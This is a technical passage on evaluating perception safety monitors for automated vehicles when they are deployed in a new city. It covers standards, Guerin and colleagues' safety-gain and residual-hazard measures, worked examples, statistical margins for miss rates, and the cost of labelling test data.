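- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their data and their use after launch.
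- **UL 4600** is built around a safety case for driverless products. It does not set a pass mark for safety, so the developer has to justify what counts as good enough.

Under ISO 21448, field monitoring is a process that the company runs, and a perception monitor in the car does not replace it. The monitor can contribute data to that process, but if its miss rate rises in a new city, its alarms will not show the increase.

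Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns for deep learning in perception, grouped by whether they arise from the open world, the data, the network or its evaluation. They treat the training, validation and test sets as samples of the real domain. Splitting one collection into these three sets can't reveal what the whole collection lacks. They recommend analysing and reducing the gap between the collected data and the operating domain, and name monitoring for unfamiliar data as one possible measure.

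They also distinguish the operating domain as people describe it from the distribution of sensor data it produces. "Urban streets, daytime, no snow" describes Boston and Singapore equally well for part of the year, yet planners trained in one city did worse in the other. A safety case that relies only on the description could therefore treat a new city as already covered.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

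Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that relate a monitor's errors to the safety of the car. Each compares average scores for what happens after a prediction, which is scored separately for safety and for progress on the car's task.

- **Safety gain** is the safety score with the monitor minus the safety score without it.
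- **Residual hazard** is the safety score with a perfect perception model minus the safety score with the actual model and its monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the task score without the monitor minus the task score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest version, the safety score of a frame is 0 if the model is wrong and no alarm sounds, and 1 otherwise. With failure prevalence π, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, and a cost of 1 for each false alarm, the measures become

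safety gain = π(1 − *m*), residual hazard = π*m*, availability cost = (1 − π)*f*.

In an invented example, the monitored model fails on 5 per cent of frames in its home city, and the monitor misses 20 per cent of these failures. In a new city, the model fails on 15 per cent of frames, and the monitor misses 40 per cent of the failures.

| Per 100 frames | Home city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5 | 15 |
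| Failures caught (safety gain) | 4 | 9 |
| Undetected failures (residual hazard) | 1 | 6 |

The residual hazard is six times as large in the new city, rising from 1 undetected failure per 100 frames to 6. It would have risen to 3 if only the model had become worse, and to 2 if only the monitor had. Because the two effects multiply, a safety case needs to account for both the monitor's transfer gap and the model's losses.

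Safety gain more than doubles in the new city because there are more failures to catch. A company that reported only this measure could make the monitor look more valuable while the car became less safe. Counting successful alarms can also understate how much worse the monitor performs. If it missed 80 per cent of failures in the new city, it would catch 3 per 100 frames instead of the 4 it caught at home, but undetected failures would rise from 1 to 12.

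If the perception model fails on 15 in 100 frames, the monitor can miss at most 6.7 per cent of those failures to keep undetected failures at 1 in 100 frames. With the normally distributed scores of the earlier threshold example, lowering the miss rate from 20 to 6.7 per cent raises the false-alarm rate from 12 to 31 per cent. The false-alarm rate would be higher still if the monitor ranked frames less well in the new city than in its home city. Improving the perception model before launch may therefore be more practical than lowering the threshold.

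Some undetected failures are more dangerous than others, and the measures can take this into account. Guerin and colleagues mention a missed pedestrian on the pavement, who is less likely to be hit than one in the road. A false alarm can also reduce safety, for example by making a car brake hard in fast traffic. Enough such alarms would make the safety gain negative.

Engineers calculate the measures from a labelled test set, which has to represent the operating domain. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results are valid only for one perception model in one domain and may not hold for others. They consider it unrealistic to evaluate safety monitors independently of where they will be used.

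### A test record for a new city

A single AUROC from the home city leaves out most of what the calculation above requires. The following record would supply it.

| Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| What training and test data share: drives, streets, cities, sensors | Shared streets may raise the score |
| Versions of the monitored model and monitor, and the definition of failure | Old scores may not apply after a change |
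| The threshold, with proof that it was fixed before anyone scored data from the new city | A threshold chosen with the new city's labels hides a shift in scores |
| Failure prevalence, miss rate and false-alarm rate for each city | An average can hide one bad city |
| Confidence intervals computed over drives, and over cities where there are several | Frames from one drive are not independent |
| The same figures for a simple monitor that uses only the model's outputs | A complex monitor may add nothing |

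For a launch in a new city, the main test should use the company's own cars and software in a city that supplied no training data for either the monitored model or the monitor. The company should also run a test in its home city, on streets that supplied no training data for either. If the monitor does badly on those streets, the problem is not specific to the new city.

It can be sensible to reset the monitor's threshold using some local failures, but engineers then need to test it on other local drives and report results for both the old and new thresholds. The results for the old threshold show how the monitor would perform in a city where nobody had collected labels yet.

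Suppose a company records 40 drives in the new city with ten failures on each, and the monitor misses 20 per cent of the 400 failures. If the failures were independent, the miss rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between failures on the same drive, the design effect is 3.7 and the margin is about 7.5 points. The true miss rate could then plausibly be as high as 27 or 28 per cent, and in a cautious safety case the company would calculate the residual hazard from that figure.

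A monitor's average miss rate over several cities is only a limited guide to its miss rate in the next one. If six cities that supplied no training data have an average miss rate of 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8 points between them, the 95 per cent interval is 17 to 33 per cent for the average but 3 to 47 per cent for a seventh city. This assumes that city miss rates are normally distributed and that the seventh city is a random draw, though companies choose where to launch. The six-city average alone would therefore not justify launching without local tests.

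An output-based monitor matched more complex ones in the tests by Advani and colleagues, but in the BMW results, the predictor that used only the curvature and length of the planned paths did much worse than the one that used camera images. The images may contain better evidence of trouble, or they may help the predictor recognise Munich's junctions. Testing both predictors in another city would help decide between these explanations. If the path-based predictor did as well as the image-based one there, it would be easier to justify in a safety case, because engineers can check directly what it responds to.

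The comparison can also show which failures a monitor misses. Kuhn trained another failure predictor to find a segmentation network's errors. On average, it outperformed simpler, general methods that estimate uncertainty from the network's outputs, but those methods did better on rare classes with few training examples. They could therefore be the better choice in a city where such classes are more common.

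### Cost and scarce labels

Companies may object that such a record takes too long and costs too much, although TUM (2021), the university where Kuhn did this work, presented the training data as a by-product of test drives. Every critical situation on a drive adds an example, and the safety drivers, who have to be in the cars anyway, label the data for free when they intervene. However, Kuhn admits that his method needs months of driving before anyone can train a predictor, and that smaller projects may struggle to collect enough data.

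Estimating a miss rate of 20 per cent to within 5 points takes about 250 independent failures. BMW's test vehicles recorded roughly 425 disengagements a month, so they would record that many in two to three weeks. With the design effect of 3.7, it would take about two months. A company starting in a new city with a handful of cars would need much longer, or would have to accept a wider margin of error.

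Perception failures are more common than disengagements, but annotators have to find them. In the example's home city, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, about one in 87 frames without an alarm contains a missed failure. Annotators would have to label about 4,300 such frames, sampled at random, to find 50 missed failures.

Engineers can reduce this work by concentrating on suspicious frames. With several perception models, as in the architecture of Aslam and colleagues, they could label every silent frame on which the models disagree and a random 1 in 50 of the other silent frames. Each missed failure found in the random sample then counts as 50 in the estimate. The random sample is needed because all the models may overlook the same pedestrian, but the estimate will be imprecise if it depends on a few such cases.

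Storing the raw data is also expensive. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating a function such as highway driving may take 6.62 billion kilometres of testing. At the 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre that their project's vehicle produces, that would be about 220 million terabytes. Testing the monitor alone requires far less data, because error rates can be estimated from sampled frames without waiting for rare crashes. This can't replace evidence on crashes, since it doesn't measure how often an undetected perception failure harms anyone.

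Software updates add to the cost, because a new version of the monitored model can make different mistakes. The type of label determines how much work has to be repeated. Boxes drawn around cars and pedestrians describe the scene, so engineers can run the new model on the old recordings and find its errors automatically. A disengagement shows only that the old software had difficulty, and the new software might have handled the same junction without help. Labelled scenes are therefore the better investment for a company that updates its cars often, even though disengagements are cheaper to collect.
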